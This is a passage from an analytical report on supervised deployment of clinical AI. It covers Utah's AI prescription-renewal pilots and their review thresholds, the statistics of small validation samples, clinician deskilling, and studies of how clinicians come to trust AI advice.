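Deskilling matters more during a supervised stage than after the AI has earned full authority, because the hospital still depends on clinicians to catch the AI's errors. If a system is reliably better than clinicians at a task, losing the unaided skill may be acceptable, much as most people can manage without long division.

Suppose an AI is wrong in 200 of 10,000 cases. Clinicians correct half of its errors and change 0.5% of its right answers to wrong ones, so they remove 100 errors and add 49. After a year of working with the AI, they correct only a quarter of its errors but still change 0.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. They now remove 50 errors and add 49, so their supervision barely reduces errors even though the AI is no worse.

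The agreement rate would meanwhile rise from 98.5% to 99.0%, because clinicians would override fewer of the AI's answers. A hospital that took this as a sign that the AI had improved might give it more authority just when the clinicians supervising it had become less able to notice a fault.

This gives hospitals a reason to keep the stage as short as the evidence allows, and to measure clinicians as well as the AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular work or simulations with the AI off. Hospitals need to start measuring unaided performance before they introduce the AI, so that they have a baseline.

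Working without AI some of the time may not be enough to preserve skill. In the Polish centers, doctors did nearly half of the examinations after the start-up period with the AI off, and detection fell in those examinations. Sessions without AI might work better if doctors found out afterward what they had missed. For example, the software could run silently and show its marks once the doctor had finished looking, while there was still time to check the marked spots.

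A hospital can also rotate reviewers so that some of them work without the AI for long periods. Rotation becomes harder if the supervised stage has no end. Most of the doctors who now review AI decisions trained without AI, but if physicians always had to approve every decision, the reviewers would eventually be people who had never done the task alone.

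## What a period of physician review can prove: the Utah prescribing pilots

Utah has put in writing when physicians in its pilots may stop approving an AI's prescriptions. The case counts and some of the pass marks are public, so one can work out how much each phase could prove.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, runs the pilots. The office can set aside a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency responsible for the rule agrees.

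### The agreement with Doctronic

Doctronic runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with physicians. Its pilot went live in January 2026, when the Utah Department of Commerce announced it in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms and, despite its title, carries signatures from October 2025.

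Under the agreement, the AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician wrote the original. It may not start a drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The list of about 190 permitted drugs also excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 6, 2026).

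A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The AI reads the drug and dose and checks them against Surescripts, a network that holds records of prescriptions.
3. It asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and blood tests.
4. It applies clinical guidelines and either sends the renewal to the pharmacy or escalates the case to a physician.

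The AI must escalate if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the case is too complex. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to one.

The signed agreement sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterward. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Autonomous operation begins with the second phase.

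The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a human. But it sets no pass mark for any of these measures. It calls the software a "multi-agent AI system" and names no underlying model.

Doctronic's evidence before the pilot came from urgent care rather than prescription renewals. Its proposal cites a company study of 500 video visits, in which the AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug is a different task from diagnosing a new complaint, so the study could justify a trial of renewals but little more.

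### Which 250, and which 10%

Published accounts disagree about when physicians stop approving renewals in advance. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, gives the threshold as 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by review of a random sample of about 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also describes a 10% sample in phase two.

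The way the 250 prescriptions are counted changed after the parties signed. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot was originally due to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medications advances separately after reaching 250 prescriptions, and the office must still approve the move.

The 10% figure seems to be assigned to the wrong phase. In the signed agreement, 10% is the top of the range for phase three, and the office's list of contract changes does not include a smaller review in phase two. In an April 2026 letter, state officials also described phase two as review soon after each prescription and phase three as random sampling.

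The change to 250 per group is large. The drug list attached to the agreement has at least nine classes, including cardiovascular and mental health drugs. If those are the groups, the whole list will reach phase two only after physicians have approved at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance. Commonly prescribed classes will get there sooner.

The count is of patients in the agreement, but of prescriptions in the office's account of the amended rule. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If the AI misses a patient's kidney disease, it may repeat the mistake on each prescription, so reviewing 250 prescriptions can provide less evidence than reviewing 250 patients.

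### Legion and Nolla

Utah has since signed agreements with other companies. Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic, had its agreement by early April 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026). Its AI renews maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety, and must hand the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

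Nolla Health's AI does more, because it can diagnose acne and start treatment. It uses photographs of the face and answers to structured questions, and can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot is open to adults without severe acne and ends on October 5, 2027.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
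|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew some psychiatric drugs | Diagnose acne and prescribe topical treatment |
| Approval before issue | 250 prescriptions in each drug group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Review of every case afterward | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | 500 patients |
| Later review | 5% to 10% a month | Random monthly sample | Regular sample |
| Agreement rate needed | No figure in the signed agreement | Above 98%, then above 99% | At least 95% |
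| Latest reported phase | Phase one, August 2026 | Not given in the state's fact sheet | Began in fall 2026 with approval of each prescription |

Legion's thresholds come from a Utah Department of Commerce fact sheet, which contains no results. Nolla's come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office also requires two independent physicians to approve each prescription in the first stage, and it requires the AI to miss no "hard stops", the conditions that should make it hand over a case. The office describes weekly reviews in the second stage and monthly audits of at least 10% in the third. ASCO AI in Oncology instead reports daily reviews followed by a weekly sample.

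Two other pilots, August AI's for renewals and Expect Fitness's for pelvic floor therapy, had not begun by early October.

Doctronic's slow progress shows that moving through the stages takes more than the passage of time. Its 12-month agreement began in October 2025, with the state to decide on any extension. In August 2026, its physicians were still approving every prescription renewal.

### The first five months

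The state published results from Doctronic's first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

| AI's decision | Requests | Reviewer accepted it | Reviewer did not |
|---|---|---|---|
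| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 |
| Escalate | 280 | 193 | 87 |
| Total | 1,000 | 848 | 152 |

The overall agreement rate was therefore about 85%, but the two kinds of disagreement have very different consequences. An unnecessary escalation takes a physician's time and may delay a refill, while an unsafe renewal can hurt someone, so the 65 matter most for safety.

When the first physician did not approve a renewal, they usually wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and had not concluded that the drug was wrong for the patient, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician reviewed the request and in most cases thought the extra information was unnecessary. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises the agreement rate from 91% to 97%.

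Neither figure would meet Legion's first threshold of more than 98%. The 97% would meet Nolla's threshold of 95%, but the 91% would not, so the same AI decisions would pass or fail Nolla's threshold depending on whose judgment is used as the standard.

The second review can only raise the score, because it covers only the cases where the first physician objected. The first physician questioned nine of every 100 renewals the AI recommended, and the second agreed with the AI on about six of those nine. Nobody knows how many of the other 91 a second physician would have questioned.

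Suppose second physicians would question nine in every 100 renewals overall, as the first physicians did. They questioned three of the nine that the first physicians had questioned, so the other six would come from the 91 that the first physicians approved. By this rough estimate, both physicians would approve only 85 of the 100.

| A renewal counts as appropriate if | Agreement | Above 98%? | At least 95%? |
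|---|---|---|---|
| Both physicians approve | About 85% (estimate) | No | No |
| The first physician approves | 91% | No | No |
| Either physician approves | 97% | No | Yes |

Nolla's first stage uses the strictest of these rules to decide what reaches the pharmacy, since two physicians must approve.

By the same estimate, two physicians would both approve 85 of 100 renewals and both question three, so they would agree on 88. That is close to the AI's 91% and consistent with the State of Utah's slides for the medical board in *Healthcare AI*, which report that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other.

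It would be better to measure how often physicians disagree with each other than to estimate it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* calls for companies to publish this measured rate alongside the rate at which physicians disagree with the AI. To measure it, two physicians would have to review a random set of cases separately, because a physician who knows that a colleague has objected may judge a case differently from one who sees it fresh.

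### A pass mark that no system could reach

Disagreement between physicians also limits how high an honest agreement rate can go. When two physicians disagree about a renewal, the AI can match only one of them. If they disagree on 12 cases in 100, the AI must disagree with each physician on at least six, on average. Even a perfect system could then score no more than 94%, which would fail Legion's test.

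A system can reach 98% only if physicians reviewing the same cases separately agree with each other at least 96% of the time. That may be realistic for Legion, whose patients are stable and whose drug list is narrower. It looks unattainable on Doctronic's cases unless the cases or the way physicians review them changes.

Both could change without the AI's judgment getting any better. The AI could escalate more of the hard cases, leaving mostly easy renewals to be scored. That might be a sensible way to run the service, but it would also send more work to physicians. Or the AI's recommendation could anchor the physicians, since they see it before they decide. The more readily they go along with it, the sooner the AI passes a strict agreement threshold.

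The reviewers in the first five months were Doctronic's own physicians. The published figures also come from the company, which gains if its AI advances. The physicians questioned 9% of renewals and called 31% of escalations overcautious, so they were not simply approving whatever they saw. But nobody outside the company can tell from these percentages whether other physicians would have questioned 5% or 20% of renewals. The state has started an independent evaluation, and its slides list outside validation of the company's data among the changes to the pilot.

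### What 250 cases can rule out

Even with perfect reviewers, 250 cases is a small number. If a failure occurs at rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For 250 cases, it is about 1.2%. A system that fails on average once in every 84 cases would get through 250 without a failure about one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates the bound.

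When reviewers do find disagreements, the bound is higher:

| Result | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| No failures in 250 cases | 1.2% |
| 4 disagreements in 250 | 3.6% |
| No failures in 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 9 disagreements in 1,000 | 1.6% |

Legion's AI can disagree with physicians in at most four of its first 250 cases and still score above 98%. A system that passes with four disagreements could have a true disagreement rate of nearly 4%. In the next 1,000 cases, the AI can have at most nine disagreements.

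The thresholds also let some bad systems through and stop some good ones. The table shows the chance that a system with a given long-run agreement rate would meet each one:

| True agreement rate | Above 98% in 250 cases | Above 99% in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | Almost none |
| 98% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

The second test is much better at separating good systems from mediocre ones, but it takes place after patients have received their prescriptions. A state that wanted the stronger evidence first could require physicians to approve all 1,250 prescriptions in advance, which would take more of their time.

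Repeated attempts would weaken the first test. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% has a 13% chance of passing on one attempt, but about a 50% chance of passing at least once in five attempts on new cases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's rule that a missed benchmark stops the advance helps, provided a company can't make a small change and restart the test.

Serious harms are rarer than disagreements, and the review periods are too short to find them reliably. A harm that occurs once in 5,000 renewals has about a 5% chance of appearing in 250 renewals and a 22% chance of appearing in 1,250. Reviewers would need to check about 15,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If they checked 10% of renewals, the AI would have to issue about 150,000 before they had checked that many.

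Not every pilot needs 15,000 approvals in advance. If an acne cream causes a rash in one in 5,000 patients, that is tolerable, and a patient can stop using the cream. But when a rare error could kill someone, such as continuing a drug that should have been stopped and that then causes a fatal heart rhythm, a clean record in 250 cases provides very little reassurance, and it is safer to keep that drug off the list.

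Utah has done this for flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause them. The drug was on Doctronic's original list, in the same class as common statins and blood pressure drugs. With 250 cases spread over about 190 drugs, reviewers would see an average of 1.3 renewals per drug, and possibly none for flecainide. Even if they reviewed 250 cardiovascular renewals, nearly all might be for statins.

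That risk came up because members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards read the list and objected in public. The agreement data could hardly have exposed it. The office proposed removing flecainide in its May memo and has since removed both flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills.

### When the physician and the AI are both wrong

A physician and an AI that lack the same fact can agree on a wrong answer.

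This is a real possibility for renewals, because Doctronic's AI relies on the patient's answers and on Surescripts. According to the office's May memo, a record of filled prescriptions leaves out most of what a clinic knows. It may not show that the patient's kidneys are failing, that a hospital stopped the drug last week, or that a patient on an antidepressant has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. Doctronic's physicians used what the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate.

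Suppose the AI recommends 1,000 renewals, and 20 of the patients have test results at another clinic that make the drug unsafe. Neither the AI nor the reviewer can see these results, so all 20 unsafe renewals go through. The reviewer questions 15 other renewals for unrelated reasons. The agreement rate is 98.5%, which meets Legion's first threshold.

For the same reason, the increase from 91% to 97% is less reassuring than it looks. If the first physician asks for a kidney test and the second says it isn't needed, the second opinion counts in the AI's favor even though nobody has done the test. Testing those patients would show which physician was right, and would probably be more useful than a third opinion.

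The office considered making access to medical records a condition of renewal. Its memo lists three options: require the records or a free video visit, recommend them and note why patients refuse, or leave the pilot unchanged. The office chose to recommend them. According to the memo, about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could shut out people who have the most trouble getting a refill.

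The memo also argues that ordinary renewals often happen without full records too. Covering doctors approve them from a queue with little individual review, telehealth companies issue them to patients they have never met, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill without calling the prescriber. Ordinary practice is a fair standard of comparison, but the office concedes that a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face, and that a full history matters most in long-term illness, the kind Doctronic handles.

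The memo also cites the drug list as a safeguard, since the list is meant to exclude drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it calls for recent laboratory values before the AI renews the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban over the longer term, and for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. For those drugs at least, the missing record seems to matter a good deal.

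The office could use the patients who share their records to measure how often the record changes a decision. The AI would first decide without the record, and a physician would then check the decision against it. A strict requirement would be hard to justify if the record changed 1 decision in 1,000, but the present arrangement would be hard to defend if it changed 1 in 20.

### What a silent trial would add

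A silent trial would remove phase one's risk of anchoring. It could also use physicians at an ordinary clinic, who have the patient's full record and no stake in the company.

Such a trial can run on many more cases. A large clinic network could accumulate the 15,000 renewals needed to look for one-in-5,000 errors without exposing patients to those errors. Reviewers would need to examine only the cases where the AI and the clinic disagreed, plus a random sample of those where they agreed. Without that sample, the trial would miss errors that both made.

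Doctronic's system can't be tested in a fully silent trial because it has to question patients, but a trial could come close. Patients could answer its questions as usual, and the software could hide its recommendation until a physician had decided. This would take little more physician time than phase one does. The resulting agreement rate would be free of anchoring on the AI's recommendation, though the physician would still be relying on the AI's questions.

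Neither arrangement shows what happens when the AI acts alone. Patients may answer more carelessly once they know no doctor is waiting to check their answers, and pharmacists may become more or less vigilant. Phase two can reveal some of this, so the agreement adds counts of how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. It would be even better to find out a few months later which patients had stopped the drug, had a bad reaction or gone to the hospital.

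### The medical board asks for a suspension

In an April 20, 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The signers had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and they objected that nobody had consulted them about a risk to patients.

Their medical argument was that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone must reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works each time. Without that reassessment, patients can stay on outdated or second-rate treatment for months or years.

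The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), points out that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. Officials described this arrangement as "already operating safely at the standard of care". They also complained that the board had acted outside a public meeting, and invited it to look at the data and help vet future pilots.

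The state's answer addresses the immediate danger well. With a physician approving each prescription, patients in phase one were probably at no greater risk than patients whose doctors clear a queue of refills at the end of the day. But the board was also worried about what the pilot would lead to, and having a physician in phase one provides little evidence about whether the AI can do without one in phase two.

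The same goes for the safety record. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious incidents, and disagreements that posed at most a minor-to-moderate risk. That is reassuring about the AI and physicians together, but it can't show what would have happened if the renewals physicians questioned had gone straight to the pharmacy.

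At the rates from the first five months, about 65 in every 1,000 requests would have gone out despite a question from the first physician, including about 22 that both physicians questioned. Review in phase two would catch these soon afterward, when the patient might already have the pills. That may be acceptable for an allergy spray but is less so for a blood thinner, which is a good reason to let drug groups advance separately, as the amended agreement does.

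A weakness in the board's own argument is that it describes how physicians ought to handle renewals, while the office's memo describes how they often do. If many clinics renew prescriptions without a real reassessment, an AI that asks every patient about side effects could be an improvement. Nobody in Utah has yet published a comparison of the AI's renewals with ordinary ones for similar patients, which would settle the question.

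Some physicians would object no matter what the comparison showed. The American College of Physicians holds that AI should not replace doctors' decisions, a principle that is compatible with phase one but hardly with phase two.

In response to the letter, the state formed a joint working group with the board, which now sees new proposals before approval. Officials had declined to suspend the Doctronic pilot, but they tightened it to address several of the objections, with changes to the drug list, advice on medical records and clearer terms on liability.

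### When the system changes

All this evidence concerns a particular version of the AI, used by particular patients. Doctronic's agreement provides for regular updates to guidelines and safety settings, and for clinical outcomes to feed back into training. It does not require the AI to return to phase one after an update.

Making the AI less cautious is already under discussion. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians thought 31% of its escalations were unnecessary. In its data sheet, however, the state calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

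Tuning would improve access, but the AI would also approve renewals that the earlier results do not cover. At present, out of 1,000 requests, the AI escalates 87 that physicians consider safe and 193 that they don't. Suppose a new setting approves 60 of the first group and 15 of the second. The AI would then approve 75 more renewals, one in five of which physicians do not consider safe. The 91% agreement rate came from cases the old version approved, so it does not show how often physicians would agree with the new approvals.

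Some of the old evidence can still be useful after an update. The company could run the new version on stored cases and see which decisions change. Suppose the old version made no serious errors in 1,250 cases, which puts an upper bound of 0.24% on its serious error rate, and the new version decides 2% of those cases differently. Even if every changed decision were wrong, the new version's rate would be at most about 2.24%. If physicians then checked the 25 changed decisions and found no serious errors, the bound would fall to roughly 0.5%.

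This shortcut works for a small change to a threshold but works badly when a company replaces the underlying language model, because the new model may ask different questions and get different answers, which the stored conversations can't show. The safest course then would be a new silent trial or a return to approval in advance, probably for fewer cases if the new version does well. Small technical changes can matter too, as with the kidney ultrasound model that failed when its images arrived in a different file format.

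A newer model will often be better than the one it replaces, and restarting physician review after every update would keep patients on the older model in the meantime. But a model that is better on average can still make a new mistake about one drug, and the average can hide it. The published results should at least name the version they describe, so that people can tell whether the AI now in use is the one physicians reviewed.

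The AI's error rate can also rise without any change to the AI, if its patients change. Suppose it makes errors in 0.5% of renewals for patients on one or two drugs and 4% for patients on many. If one patient in ten is on many drugs, the overall rate is 0.85%. If older patients hear about the service and that share rises to four in ten, the overall rate more than doubles, to 1.9%. The early users of a chatbot are unlikely to be typical, and the office acknowledges in its memo that it doesn't know how they differ from other patients.

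Adding new drugs raises the same problem. Pavelle hopes to add injectable diabetes and weight-loss drugs once the system has proved safe. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law and policy, warns of "scope creep", in which companies significantly change an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it got at the start. Requiring a separate 250 approvals for each new drug group would partly guard against this.

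Utah requires Nolla and other pilots that start treatment to pause autonomous prescribing and return every case to a physician after a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The same response would make sense whenever a company installs a new model or opens the service to types of patients the reviewers have hardly seen, even if nothing has gone wrong.

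## Whether working with AI builds warranted trust

A supervised stage may also change the clinicians who take part. After months with a system, they should have a better idea of when to rely on it, but whether they do depends on what "trust" means.

Stated trust is what clinicians report feeling about a system. Reliance is what they do with its advice. Warranted trust is reliance that matches how reliable the system is on the case at hand, so it sometimes means rejecting the advice. A clinician can have any one of these without the other two:

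| Clinician | Stated trust | Reliance | Warranted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the AI in a survey but dismisses its good alerts unread | Yes | No | No |
| Doubts the AI but accepts whatever it suggests, because the clinic is busy | No | Yes | No |
| Doubts an AI that is usually wrong about this clinic's patients, and rejects its advice | No | No | Yes |

Surveys measure stated trust, and the share of advice clinicians accept measures reliance. To measure warranted trust, researchers also need to know which advice was right. Clinicians with warranted trust override few of the AI's right answers (a low *u*, in the earlier notation) and many of its wrong ones (a high *v*).

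Researchers often measure trust in AI only with surveys. In the scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 28 of 57 studies reported increases in stated trust, confidence or willingness to use AI, while 11 documented a favorable change in what clinicians did. The review counts fewer overrides and fewer second opinions as favorable changes, although careless acceptance of AI advice would also produce both.

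### Accepting advice that one distrusts

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) measured trust and reliance separately. In August and September 2025, 59 nurses and 9 physicians each judged 21 short fictional cases. GPT-4 drafted the cases and recommendations, and 11 of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. After each case, participants learned whether the advice had been right and gained or lost points.

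The clinicians trusted wrong advice less than right advice, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but they still accepted half of the wrong advice and rejected 16% of the right advice. At these rates, clinicians would improve an AI's decisions only if it was right less than about 75% of the time. This assumes that every rejection of wrong advice leads to the right answer.

Clinicians would probably behave differently with an AI that was wrong less often. Most participants were nurses from a paid online panel, and nobody checked their credentials. Even so, the experiment shows that clinicians may follow bad advice even when they doubt it.

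Feedback had little effect on stated trust. The AI was wrong in more than half of the cases and participants found out each time, yet their trust fell by only about half a point between the first case and the last.

### High ratings after use

In Everett and colleagues' 2024–25 trial of a customized GPT-4, the share of the 70 physicians open to AI help with complex clinical reasoning rose from 91% to 99% after one session, an increase of about five people. About 95% said they would use the tool in their daily work, and about as many said its recommendations made them more confident in their diagnoses.

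Some of that confidence was justified, because physicians scored higher with the tool. But some scores fell after physicians saw the AI's advice, and a general question about confidence cannot show whether they felt less sure in those cases. As Everett and colleagues point out, people who volunteer for a study of AI probably already like AI.

Clinicians at Penda Health in Kenya also rated AI Consult highly after using the GPT-4o version in early 2025. Only 36 of the 57 clinicians with the tool replied to the survey by Korom and colleagues. All 36 said it improved their care, and 75% called the effect "substantial". Clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 94.5% of the AI responses they rated, but they rated only one in eight.

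Physicians who reviewed the visits provided a better guide to how much trust the tool deserved. The table shows how often they found an error, by the color of AI Consult's final response on that part of the visit:

| Final color | Diagnosis errors | Treatment errors | Errors in ordering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

A red alert about a diagnosis or treatment was worth taking seriously. A green check mark offered little reassurance, since reviewers still found treatment errors in a third of the visits that received one. For test orders, the color did not help identify errors. These rates are rough because the reviewers often disagreed with one another, but a clinician could hardly have learned the pattern from daily use.

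Confidence can also rise without a clear gain in accuracy. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reported this result after testing the AICare system with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. A study this small could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy, but if there was none, the clinicians became more confident in decisions that were no more accurate.

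### TREWS, a sepsis alarm that clinicians came to use

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) searches hospital records for signs of sepsis, an organ-damaging reaction to infection. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one US hospital between October 2018 and April 2019, after TREWS had been in use for at least six months.

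None of the clinicians fully understood the model. Some wrongly thought it compared readings with fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alarm had. The clinicians came to trust it by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues recommend it and learning how researchers had tested it.

Clinicians' behavior was consistent with this account. Over two years at five hospitals, they recorded a judgment on 89% of TREWS's 31,591 alerts, and agreed that the patient had sepsis in 38% of those. They used the alerts to decide whom to check, then judged for themselves whether the patient had sepsis.

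*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at another health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in 2023. The article credits much of TREWS's success to its developers' work with nurses and doctors. But the Epic model also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and raised many false alarms, so staff may have had good reason to distrust its alerts.

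A 2022 study found that patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die in the hospital when clinicians acted on TREWS's alerts, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. But clinicians chose which alerts to act on, so those patients may have differed in other ways. The FDA cleared the system in May 2026. Healthcare Brew's *Bayesian Health gets FDA clearance for sepsis monitor* reports that Cleveland Clinic, which has been expanding its use of the system, is also an investor in Bayesian Health, the company that sells it.

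### Losing trust after errors

Algorithm aversion, which Emanuel and colleagues blame for bad overrides, is often strongest after people see a machine make a mistake. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* attributes this partly to people expecting machines to be perfect, so any error looks like proof that the system is faulty.

If a clinician has seen an AI get 95 of 100 cases right and it gets the next one wrong, its accuracy falls from 95% to about 94%, which is little reason to stop using it. A single error can justify a larger loss of trust if it reveals a fault that will recur, as when the kidney ultrasound model failed on a new image format.

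It is therefore hard to tell aversion from good sense without knowing how accurate the AI was. In the radiography experiment *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, stated trust on a scale from 0 to 5 fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers after they had seen AI feedback on three examinations. If the AI was worse than they had expected, they were right to trust it less. (Some participants also dropped out before the final rating, which may have affected the averages.)

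*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's esophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer), provides clearer evidence of aversion. Doctors disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases. Experienced doctors were more likely than others to change to a wrong answer, and they stayed more confident whether or not the AI was right.

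The evidence that experts in medicine are more averse to AI is mixed. The scoping review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reports that experts trusted AI less or found it less helpful in four of the five studies that measured attitudes. But experts followed AI advice less often in only four of the 11 studies that measured behavior, and the other seven found no clear relationship with expertise.

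Experts may also have better reasons to disagree. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, published in October 2026, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear before and after seeing a deep-learning model's answer. The table covers the 499 assessments in which their first diagnosis differed from the AI's:

| Clinicians | Accepted the AI's diagnosis | Rejected it | Rejections that ended in the right diagnosis |
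|---|---|---|---|
| Ear specialists (professors) | 50 of 76 (66%) | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| Senior residents | 157 of 187 (84%) | 30 | 14 (47%) |
| Junior residents | 188 of 236 (80%) | 48 | 8 (17%) |

The professors rejected the AI's answer about twice as often as the senior residents did, but their rejections were about as likely to end in the right diagnosis. Their higher rejection rate therefore seems to reflect knowledge more than prejudice against machines. Still, more than half of the professors' rejections ended in a wrong diagnosis, and in some of those cases the AI was probably right.

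As a group, these clinicians showed a fair amount of warranted trust. When they and the AI disagreed, they accepted at least 84% of its right answers and at most 33% of its wrong ones. The published counts give only these limits because both may sometimes have been wrong. The clinicians followed right advice more readily than wrong advice, as did those in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues. If they had followed both equally, the claim that supervision earns warranted trust would fail. But neither study shows whether months of real use make clinicians more selective.

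### What happens over months

Few studies follow the same clinicians for months, and the ones that do mostly record opinions. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that researchers usually measure trust and reliance immediately after people use an AI. Its examples of longer studies come from legal decisions, chess and logistics. Chess players improved or stagnated depending on how they used AI feedback.

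In *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board*, Ivashchuk and Hovornyan (2026) surveyed 37 surgeons, gynecologists and family doctors in Ukraine after three and six months. The doctors used a tool that combined patient data and cancer guidelines with a large language model.

| Doctors' answers | At 3 months | At 6 months |
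|---|---|---|
| Rated it good or very good for treatment plans | 82.8% | 97.1% |
| Found it convenient | 54.2% | 94.1% |
| Would use it after the study | 54.3% | 54.7% |

Doctors came to like the tool much more, but were no more inclined to keep using it. These results come from a questionnaire that measured only opinions, so they cannot show whether the doctors had learned which recommendations to reject.

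At a hospital in Brisbane, trust fell before it partly recovered. Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, interviewed staff in the year before the hospital's eight-week rollout of a commercial AI for chest CT scans, during the rollout and in the year afterward. Four radiologists had tried the tool in 2021 and liked it. During the rollout, their colleagues complained of false alarms and clutter, and one registrar called it "a splatter approach". A year later, some used it as a final check on complicated scans, while others ignored it.

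Only nine people gave more than one interview, so some of the change may reflect differences in who was interviewed. The early test is a useful warning for a hospital planning a supervised stage, because the approval of four radiologists did not predict what the rest of the department would think.

One Brisbane consultant used the AI to spot possible abnormalities, then returned to the ordinary scan to decide what they were. This is a sensible way to use a tool that raises false alarms, but an acceptance rate would not capture it. For this reason, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that researchers should look beyond trust, reliance and acceptance to how clinicians benefit from AI in realistic work.

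Experience with AI can ease some worries and increase others. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* is an English study of software that prioritizes chest X-rays. Staff became less worried about liability and their jobs, but they found accuracy to be a bigger problem than they had expected.

Longer experience may not be enough for clinicians to learn where an AI is weak. The subtitle of *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, published in July 2026, states that physicians "struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions". Better models also give clinicians fewer errors to learn from. If an AI is right 98% of the time, a clinician who reviews 500 decisions will meet about ten errors, perhaps notice half of them, and see few of the same kind. The newer models that have replaced GPT-4 and GPT-4o may therefore deserve more trust, but also make it harder for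 any one clinician to learn when not to trust them. A hospital could help by pooling everyone's cases and telling clinicians the error rate for each type, as in the Kenyan table.

### Patients and the reviewing doctor

Patients have even less evidence for judging a medical AI. Most will use one only occasionally and may never learn whether it was right, so they have to rely on other signs, such as a doctor's approval or the hospital's reputation.

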